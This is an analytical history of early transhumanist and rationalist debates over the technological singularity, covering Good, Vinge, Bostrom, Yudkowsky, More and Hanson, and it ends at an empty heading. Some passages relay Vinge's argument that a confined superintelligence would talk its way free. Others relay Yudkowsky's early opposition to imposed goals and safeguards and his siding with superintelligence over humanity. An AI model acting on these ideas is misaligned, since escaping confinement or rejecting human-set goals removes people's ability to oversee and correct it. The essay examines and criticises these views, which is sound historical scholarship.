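# How early transhumanists and rationalists responded to predictions of a technological singularity

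## What was predicted, and who heard it first

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster, or more deeply, than people can follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named it in the early 1980s, building on a 1960s argument about machines that design better machines. For roughly two decades the idea had few followers outside science fiction and a handful of email lists. Most of those who took it seriously were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. From 2006 much of the discussion moved to the rationalist community, which grew up around two blogs on probability, bias and clear thinking. Some people in these circles rearranged their lives in response to the prediction, some expected rapid but continuous growth, and some tried to make the event safe,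 while critics saw the prediction as an old religious story retold in technical terms. They disagreed partly because the prediction combines several claims.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he gave the argument that later writers kept returning to. In steps, it runs:

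1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.
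5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good's definition and his remark that machine design takes intellect are easy to accept. The debatable claim is that an "explosion" would follow. A machine that beats every human engineer might still struggle to design something better than itself, and even if each generation does improve on the last, the size of the improvements matters. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than its predecessor, fifty generations multiply capability more than a hundredfold. If the gain starts at 10 percent and halves each generation, the total gain never gets much past 21 percent. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come and did not discuss these possibilities.

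Good answered two other objections. One was that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he replied that it could improve itself bit by bit instead. The other came from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since there are easier ways to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

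*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an earlier sketch, lays out the steps Good expected. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would then be possible at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed 1978 for the date. He admitted that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it would not. By 1965 he forecast only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

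Good left open whether this would be beneficial. He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or make humanity redundant.

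### What Vinge added

Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He used it in print the next January in a short opinion piece for the magazine Omni, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity." The image comes from physics, where a singularity is the point at the centre of a black hole at which known laws stop yielding predictions. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that they can no more see through than the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As an example, he said that a fiction writer like himself who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between,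 to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later he expanded this into a full argument for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay, better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Where Good had written about a machine, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This is weaker support than it looks because, by his own account, all but the biological route depend in large part on better hardware, and would stall together if hardware stopped improving.

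Vinge also used the hardware trend to date his prediction, expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his case for speed on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes in the world, one generation at a time, while humans can simulate them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and they could create even more intelligent minds even sooner. Vinge thought the change might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he discussed what would follow in terms of "a month or two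 (or a day or two)". The analogy makes fast progress plausible but does not establish how long it would take, and much of the later argument over hard takeoff (reaching far greater intelligence in hours to months) and soft takeoff (in years to decades) starts from that omission.

Vinge now described the limit to prediction as "an opaque wall across the future", which science-fiction writers had run into first. Many readers missed his distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A human-like mind running at very high speed would be only weakly superhuman, and people could form some idea of it. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without arriving at any human insight, and that a strongly superhuman mind might be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

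Vinge disagreed with Good about control, and thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Locking it up would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would experience one minute of their time as nearly two years, long enough to devise "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than rival machines without them, and competition would favour the rivals. Competition would also make a ban useless, in his view, because the economic and military advantage was so great that a law would only ensure that someone else got there first.

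Vinge hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, the enhancement of people through networks and interfaces, would offer a clearly safer path. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay for Whole Earth Review, he admitted that he had not found one there. He wrote that amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

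Vinge also said what would count as evidence against his prediction. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. People would then fail to automate the design of better hardware, performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

### Three claims under one word

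In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered critical comments on Vinge's essay, many of them from transhumanists. One contributor, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author at different times. He separated three claims: that technological change will become extremely rapid, which he named verticality; that superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, will arrive; and that people cannot know what will happen after the singularity, which is unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three but did not make clear which were part of the definition.

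Someone can accept superintelligence and reject verticality, expecting a machine cleverer than any scientist by 2030 but also expecting it to wait years for the results of its experiments, like everyone else. Conversely, Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", past which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge quoted the remark and noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress with no superhuman mind behind it, whereas Vinge considered that mind the essence of the singularity.

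Bostrom is the best example. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, close to Vinge's range. But he doubted that life after the singularity would be unpredictable, and made predictions about it. He thought a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Unless its makers blundered, it would keep the values they gave it, so anyone who knew those values could predict something about the world it would build. He also objected that if nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good one, because nobody can tell which present actions would help. Those who wanted to make the singularity go well therefore had to accept that its aftermath was at least partly predictable.

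### The circles that took it up

Readers of science fiction heard the prediction first. Vinge wrote about it in his novels as well as in Omni. The Long Now Foundation describes *Across Realtime* as centering on the mystery of what happened to everybody while the characters were sealed off from time. By 1989 the word "Singularity" had appeared in a story in the magazine Analog. By 1994 a piece in Science Fiction Eye, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, had joked about an "illness" whose sufferers talked excitedly about the Singularity and saw no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

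The extropians, a mostly libertarian circle around the philosopher Max More, treated the singularity as a forecast. More's magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, and he and Tom Bell later founded the Extropy Institute. Members looked forward to greatly extended lives, molecular manufacturing and the copying of minds into computers, and a singularity fitted easily with these expectations. Their email list opened in 1991. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history posted on LessWrong, lukeprog (2012) credits the list with hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. lukeprog dates the end of that period to 1998, but the programmer Wei Dai replied that the surviving archive includes messages from 1996 and 1997. Either way, outsiders cannot read the list's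 first years, so evidence of what extropians believed then has to come from magazines, journalists and later memories.

In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed for a transhumanism that academics could respect and that did not depend on libertarian politics. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI then aged twenty, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and started the SL4 email list soon afterwards. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The blog Overcoming Bias, written mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky, began in 2006, and Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009.

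The same few people appear throughout this history. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were all once part of the extropian circle. Hanson and Yudkowsky later shared a blog, where they argued about self-improving AI at such length that the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange as a book. When an extropian in 1998 and a rationalist in 2009 agree about the singularity, their agreement adds little evidence, since one may have learned the idea from the other, or they may even be the same person. Disagreement among them is more informative. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls the transhumanists "fractious", and they were, despite sharing so much reading and so many assumptions.

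The extropian Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring a singularity about or to make it go well. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) established this meaning by requiring adherents to work towards a singularity as well as to think it possible and beneficial. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened it again to mean anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

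### Truth, confidence and action

That change of meaning conflated three questions. Whether the prediction is true depends on machines, brains and economies, not on anyone's enthusiasm. How sure a person should be depends on their evidence. What they should do depends on that evidence, the stakes, and whether their actions can make a difference.

In a 1970 article that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility." He proposed an association to study the implications and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Vinge was more confident in his prediction, but he thought that no one could prevent the singularity and that people could at most nudge the conditions in which it began.

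People who agreed that machines threatened humanity still disagreed about what to do. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and demanded that people destroy every one of them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but recommended building them quickly. He reasoned that a culture that stood still would sooner or later fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster that a more capable one could have survived.

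## Those who changed their lives at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about sixteen when he borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, from a library. On page 47, Vinge wrote that when he tried to extrapolate technology straightforwardly, he "found [himself] precipitated over an abyss." He argued that creating minds greater than our own would bring history to a singularity, where extrapolation fails and people need new models. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he first thought "Yes, he's right," and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

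Vinge's sentence gives little reason for such a decision. It concerns what happens if people create greater minds, but includes no date or mechanism, and nothing to suggest that one person could make a difference. Someone could agree with it and still expect the event to be five hundred years away. But Yudkowsky already expected the technology when he encountered the sentence. He had grown up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about people with transhumanist ambitions, and had hoped to copy his mind into a computer, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. He also thought of the singularity as something in the world that Vinge had merely noticed. When Hanson complained in September 1998 that nobody was defending Vinge's own concept, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity."

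Another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen (2001), recalled in *Re: origin of ideas, civilization, reading list* that he read "True Names" in 1980 and immediately started to think in its terms. He did not consider timescales until 1995, when he got an internet connection at home and found the website of "Anders", presumably the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. He then decided that a singularity was the most likely future, "highly likely before 2006" and almost certain before 2015, and that only a civilization-wide catastrophe could prevent it before 2020. He had thought of it as an abstract event in the far future, but now he expected it within the period for which he was planning his own life. He did not explain which facts on the website had persuaded him, or what he did differently afterwards.

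The date made Clemmensen's philosophical belief a personal one, whereas Yudkowsky committed himself as soon as he read a sentence that mentioned no date. Some rationalists later praised that kind of speed. However, Yudkowsky gave this account from memory about two years afterwards, and he later stressed another motive, writing in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he had got into this in the first place to heal the planet.

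### Getting there as fast as possible

A few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky announced two web pages in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He had written *Staring into the Singularity* to emphasize "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", and he concluded that discussing life after the singularity was futile. He offered instead an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. *Algernon's Law* was a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology available at the time.

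He explained how the two fitted together that December on the Extropians list. In one of several messages titled *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he divided problems into those that people had to solve before the singularity and those they could leave until after it. He put intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology (building with molecular machines) and AI in the first group. He put reviving frozen bodies in the second, because he expected smarter minds to solve it in seconds and thought that working on it now wasted time. He concluded that people should create smarter-than-human minds as soon as possible and let them handle everything else.

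This is a good reason to set priorities, provided that the smarter minds arrive soon and want to help. Yudkowsky's evidence that greater intelligence would solve hard problems so quickly was largely personal. He described spending days on a program that kept crashing, then fixing it in about fifteen minutes when he was thinking better, and he asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. The example shows how much one programmer's performance can vary on one small task. It doesn't show whether a difference hundreds of times larger can exist, or whether it would be enough to solve problems that need experiments.

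He kept the same goal but changed his plan a good deal. In 1996 he ranked AI last among the things to work on because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. By the time of the *Principles*, he strongly favoured AI and wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a very short global war.

Yudkowsky's comment on Vinge's essay, in Hanson's 1998 collection, mentions T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. Like Vinge, he guessed that the singularity would come between 2005 and 2030, though he would not be surprised if it came the next day. He would even have given a 5 percent chance of bringing it about to EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he announced a strategy for reaching the singularity through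 open-source AI, with a new target of 2010 "assuming we get started soon."

Readers could easily mistake such statements for forecasts. In 2001 Charles Hixson took a passage in *Staring into the Singularity* literally. If computer speed doubles in 18 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings take 36 months in total, and Hixson calculated that the curve of computer speed would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* (2001) that the passage was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that even the metaphor would apply only once AIs that could do research as well as humans were running on existing chips.

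The *Principles* made this personal commitment a standard for others. Yudkowsky rated helping when a chance came along as 25 percent activism, looking for chances as 50 percent, and planning and creating them as 80 percent. He wrote that the last Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died in an accident. He also felt that his commitment let him look any suffering person in the eye. About 150,000 people die every day, and he was working to end all the death and suffering permanently.

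Others on the list thought the idea would have the opposite effect. One participant in the 1996 thread warned that it could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Peter McCluskey disagreed, and called the singularity one of the most powerful motivators possible, because a more sudden change made it easier to imagine one person making the difference between friendly and hostile machines. Sandberg (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, guessed that 95 percent of people would become passive, because responsibility for the entire future would frighten them. McCluskey had admitted to some complacency about cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, and Eugene Leitl (1996) replied in the same thread that such complacency had already done harm. He argued that the singularity might come late, and that a dying person would then need a decent freezing procedure, which nobody had bothered to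 develop.

Yudkowsky at first found it unbelievable that anyone could read about the singularity and then sit back and wait. Eight months later, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), he reported that a professor he knew had read *Staring into the Singularity*, liked it, and said, "Perhaps I'll retire". Both sides had only anecdotes and guesses about how most people would react.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

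Hurrying makes sense only if the result is worth having, and Yudkowsky believed it would be. He gave his reasons in another message in the thread, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), which was about the "Powers", a name used in Vinge's fiction for godlike superintelligences.

Yudkowsky argued that any mind with goals benefits from asking what justifies them. A person crossing the room for a tissue, for example, can stop if they notice one within reach. Most goals serve other goals. The person wants the tissue to blow their nose, and wants to blow their nose to stop an itch, which evolution made unpleasant. The chain eventually ends in goals that come from evolution or upbringing and have no justification. A mind that questioned everything would therefore look for a goal that justified itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life. Like a First Cause, it would depend on nothing else, so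 it should be the same for every observer. If it could override the goals a Power started with, the Power would act on it and would be ethical.

This argument is attractive because people need not know what is good before they build the machine. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to bring it about. If their own existence was evil, they would work that out too, and stop. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998), his longer response to the other comments, explains why he expected rational goals to win. If a goal that somebody merely put there fades out once as a machine repeatedly redesigns itself, nothing will bring it back, but the machine can always work out again a goal that it has reasons for. He gave an 85 percent chance that rational goals become certain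 to win at some level of intelligence, at least in AIs that humans could design, but he did not derive the figure.

The argument also led him to oppose safeguards. He warned in the comment that an order to serve humans is useless if "humans" can come to mean robots and "serve" exterminate. For that reason, he thought imposed goals were "a hideously bad idea" and wanted people to influence an AI only with truthful logic.

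Other extropians attacked the idea of a goal that justifies itself. Eric Watt Forste, whom Yudkowsky (1996) quoted in the thread, objected that justification is a relation between two different things, so "self-justifying" has no content. Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. To him, he said, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. He added that a Power's presence would not change the value he put on his own life, though what value the Power would put on it was an open question. In a later reply, Sullivan pointed out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning of Life was, yet assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical.

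In his contribution to the 1998 comments, Bostrom rejected the argument's premise. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt against its purpose and choose a worthier one. Humans might do that, though perhaps not even they would, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Its sole aim could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and Bostrom found this implausible only because nobody would want to build such a thing. Yudkowsky thought an intelligent mind would treat a goal without a justification as a flaw and repair it. But a machine with this aim would presumably judge any repair by the number of benches that would result, and reject one that led to fewer. Yudkowsky's position required that reasoning alone could motivate a mind that does not already care about being moral, and he had no argument that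 it could.

Yudkowsky admitted part of this. In the thread he wrote that he could not disprove that Powers not bound by ethics existed, and that much depended on how far a Power could redesign itself. In the comment he granted that he was assuming that moral questions were questions of truth. He wrote that if they were not, he "could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

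Even if the argument works, humans might not survive. In 1996 Yudkowsky wrote that the Powers would be ethical "and they won't knock us off." He added that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for atoms. Sullivan replied, "I care." By September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms." In *Singularity Analysis* he said the outcome depended on whether superintelligences would need the atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed every month. Because of his ethics, his first loyalty was to the singularity. He warned readers of the 1998 comment about this and said that in a conflict between "Us or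 Them, I'm with Them."

### The same choice at any odds

Once he had accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, Yudkowsky needed a case for hurrying that did not depend on survival. He gave one in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, where he wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether the chances of the bad outcomes were 0 percent or 90 percent. With the reasons he added in the *Principles*, the choice looks like this:

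| | If superintelligence upgrades people | If superintelligence kills people |
|---|---|---|
| **Hurry** | People alive now gain endless life and growth | Everyone dies soon, and something greater takes humanity's place |
| **Delay** | Later generations gain it, while people alive now die of old age or in a war | People live ordinary lives for longer, until superintelligence, war or the end of a habitable universe kills them |

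Hurrying is better in the left column, by some amount G. Suppose it is worse in the right column by an amount L, the value of the human lives that delay would have made possible. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills people, hurrying is the better bet when

(1 − *p*) × G > *p* × L, or *p* < G / (G + L).

Hurrying is still right at 90 percent only if G is at least nine times L. Yudkowsky made L small through a value judgement. He wrote that every earlier generation had died, so it was no special tragedy if his did too. Humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years, and he asked whether it was so horrible for it to die "giving birth to something greater", which would give meaning to all the ancestors. If creating the greater thing is worth more than the human years lost, L is negative, so hurrying is better whether or not humanity survives, and the choice no longer depends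 on *p*. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in the *Principles*, where he wrote that even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share."

Someone who values human lives for their own sake gets a different answer. If delay could preserve a long human future and L is a hundred times G, hurrying is wrong once *p* exceeds about 1 percent.

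Yudkowsky also had a defence that didn't depend on welcoming a successor. He thought people could not delay the danger for long, because somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. If delay only postpones the same gamble, at the same odds, by a few decades, then L is those decades of ordinary life, weighed against endless life for everyone now living. Someone who loves humanity could accept that bet at quite a high *p*. Yudkowsky's four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to stay alive.

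This version assumes that delay would not change the odds. If people could use thirty years to reduce *p* from 50 percent to 10, hurrying would add 40 percentage points to the chance of losing everyone. Yudkowsky argued that delay would make the odds worse, because enforcing it would take coercion, which would drive the work into the hands of rogue states or terrorists. That objection applies to bans, but not to a delay that researchers choose so they can make the machine safer. Safety work later became his main concern.

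He reasoned similarly, but more soundly, about the possibility that life has no meaning. He wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that if a superintelligence discovered that all goals have zero value, that possibility "cancels out" of any decision about how to spend one's effort. This is correct because every choice would then have the same value, whereas human extinction cancels out only for someone who does not much mind when it happens.

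Yudkowsky also said that because his plans did not depend on the odds, he could evaluate arguments about them "calmly and without worry", with no need to distort his philosophy to avoid unacceptable outcomes. A person whose life's work makes sense only if the danger is small does have a motive to conclude that it is small. But his approach also meant that almost nothing he learned about the danger could change what he did.

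### Powers beyond understanding

Sullivan's longest objection was to the claim that the Powers would think in ways no human could follow. He wrote in an essay that he had seen nothing to suggest that belief in such minds was "anything more than religious faith." The essay began as a post to the Extropians list, and Hanson included it among the 1998 comments.

Sullivan argued against a model that Yudkowsky called a Perceptual Transcend, in which everything a mind could once understand with effort becomes obvious to it, and the complicated ideas of one generation become the simple building blocks of the next. Yudkowsky thought that one such step would let a mind take in all human knowledge in a flash, as people now take in a picture. Sullivan agreed that this mind would be much quicker and would invent things that people could not invent in any practical time, but he denied that its ideas would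 be beyond them in principle. He reasoned that people are already general-purpose computers, in the sense that a person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any computation. He compared the gap between a human and a Power to the gap between an old processor and a new one. A difference in kind would be like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no evidence for another such step above humans.

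In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky answered that working through a process is different from understanding it. He gave the example of a machine whose behaviour cannot be reproduced by anything with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states. A person with unlimited time could follow it one step at a time, but their brain, with about 10^14 connections, could never hold the whole pattern. A dog trained to push the right tokens around would not understand the calculation either.

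This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that simulation amounts to understanding. It is weaker against Sullivan, who had already allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory. Their remaining disagreement was over whether lack of memory counts as a difference in kind, which may not matter much in practice. Yudkowsky was inclined to bet that the Powers' behaviour, as far as humans could observe it, would follow a few simple rules, because the main questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

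His moral argument depended on at least that much predictability. It can be possible to predict what an incomprehensible mind will achieve if its goal is known. A beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without foreseeing a single move, because the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. But the extropians disagreed about what the Powers would try to do.

Sullivan would call it a singularity if minds a thousand times faster than ours arose and swamped everyone, though he thought this neither inevitable nor especially likely. He suspected that a singularity was largely a matter of perspective. Progress bewilders people who don't change along with it, as hunter-gatherers discovered when they met industrial societies. But the people causing the changes, and those eagerly following them, were constantly revising their ideas, and he found it implausible that even they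 would be unable to keep up.

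## A surge rather than a singularity: the extropians who expected continuous change

Like Sullivan, several other extropians in Hanson's 1998 debate thought that machines would one day outthink people, but expected change to speed up without a sudden break.

Hanson organised the debate because conversations about the singularity tended to range too widely for anyone to examine one idea properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment on Vinge's writings. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson himself. The announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge then answered the commenters one by one, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. Those who were invited but did not comment included Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky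 and Hans Moravec, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. The comments are therefore good evidence of what informed enthusiasts thought, but we can infer little from them about how specialists would have judged the idea.

### More's two doubts

Max More split the prediction into two assumptions. One was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. Vinge had found that most audiences balked at human-level AI but easily accepted the step from there to superintelligence. More, by contrast, had no doubt that people would build human-level AI at some point, but saw no reason to expect a quick jump from there.

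More granted that it would probably be easy to make such a machine run faster. But a very fast human-like mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, would still need help from slower minds, and would still have a human's limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. A few such minds would hardly change the world. Millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but no radical break. He also saw no reason why they would quickly make themselves cleverer. He pointed out that human-level intelligences already existed, and that people who studied cognition had not worked out how to make them more intelligent. One AI might think faster than one person, but a community of people could do as well by dividing up the problem. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

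The comparison with human scientists is incomplete, because they can't rewrite their own brains or make ten thousand copies of their best colleague, and a program might be able to do both. Adding researchers also helps only when they can work in parallel. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians will finish it little sooner than one, but a single mathematician thinking a thousand times faster will finish it in a thousandth of the time. More's point about experiments is stronger, because faster thinking doesn't speed up cell growth or metal fatigue.

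The other assumption was that everything would change within hours, days or at most weeks of the first superhuman mind. More rejected this even if the leap in intelligence itself was sudden, writing, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He gave the recent example of computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity gains began to appear, as companies reorganised their work around them. How fast things changed would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought they would most likely come from a closer union of people and machines, which could spread quickly but not instantly.

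More wrote that physical change would take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" arrived before the superintelligence did. This exception matters because those who predicted an overnight transformation usually expected the superintelligence to invent such tools itself, and quickly. His second argument therefore works against them only if inventing and building the tools would also be slow, and his main support for that was his argument about experiments.

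### Hanson on easy gains

Hanson began with a scenario that he thought lay behind many people's expectations. An engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter, which makes it slightly quicker at achieving the next 1 percent. If the first step takes a month and every later step takes the same amount of work, each step is about 1 percent shorter than the last. Infinitely many steps then fit into 101 months, so intelligence goes to infinity in under nine years.

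The picture depends on the work staying equally hard, but Hanson thought it would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. If each step takes 2 percent more work than the one before, the added work outweighs the engineer's gain in speed, so each step takes longer than the last and intelligence grows roughly in a straight line.

His evidence came from cases in which people had improved their ability to improve. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls because teachers cover the most valuable ideas first. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but he wrote that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," so Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip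 can do, had not accelerated.

Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a faster rate of growth. If new machines let people finish certain calculations in half the time, some goods become cheaper to make and world output jumps once. The economy then grows from its new level at about the same rate as before. Hanson agreed that larger economies seem to grow faster, so a jump might raise the growth rate a little. But that process had been going on for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect more than a continuation of the acceleration already visible in history.

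Hanson accepted that within a century there would probably be people who had copied their minds into computers and sped themselves up. He even expected spurts of growth, partly because such people would no longer have to reproduce at a biological pace. He objected mainly to Vinge's timing and to the claim that nobody could know what came afterwards, which he thought had stopped many clever people from thinking about it.

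### What explosive growth would require

A few months earlier, Hanson (1998) had worked out the economics in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years.

His model is about investment. People prefer to consume now rather than later, by about 3 percent a year, and they also expect to be richer later, which makes an extra dollar worth less to them then. Investors therefore want a return of

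*r* = *p* + *a* × *g*,

where *p* is their impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *a* measures aversion to risk and is about 1. In 1995 *g* was about 2 percent, which gives a return of 5 percent. Total growth, including population growth *n*, equals the fraction of capital that people put into making more capital, *s*, times the total return on it, *A*. Investors keep only a share *i* of that return, because others can copy their ideas. Putting these together gives

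*A* = (*p* − *a* × *n*) / (*i* − *a* × *s*).

When people save little, the denominator is large and changes slowly. Better technology then makes more projects worth doing, so people save more, but the return hardly moves and growth stays slow. As *s* approaches *i*, the denominator shrinks towards zero. Returns and growth can then rise without limit, provided technology supplies enough good projects. Hanson used historical growth rates to estimate how close the world had come to that point.

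| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Return to investors | Savings, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

If the last column kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 100 percent around 2150. This forecast is fragile because it extends a line through four points. The earliest point rests on data from two countries, and Hanson called that estimate very crude. He also didn't know the true value of *i*, which he admitted was a cause for concern.

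The paper is more convincing on why one invention could not easily bring the date forward. A brilliant invention may create a few projects with enormous returns, but investors race to be first and start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, which uses up most of the excess. To raise growth, a technology has to improve the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding. That means improving almost everything, and bottlenecks make that hard. Even if power stations could make electricity for nearly nothing, consumers would gain little at first, because they pay mostly for its delivery. Likewise, the price of computers was falling quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the jobs they were meant to do was not.

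Human-level AI is the obvious candidate for a technology broad enough to pass this test. Specialised labour is one of Hanson's main bottlenecks, and machines that could do any human job would remove it in every industry at once, though land, energy and regulatory approval would still cause delays. The paper doesn't examine this case, and Hanson later expected much faster growth. In an article that Econlib (2008) quoted, he reasoned that if a new transition followed the pattern of the past two, the world economy would soon double in between a week and a month. That would be far faster than anything More had in mind, but Hanson was still describing the growth of a whole economy, as he had in 1998.

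### Curves about to peak

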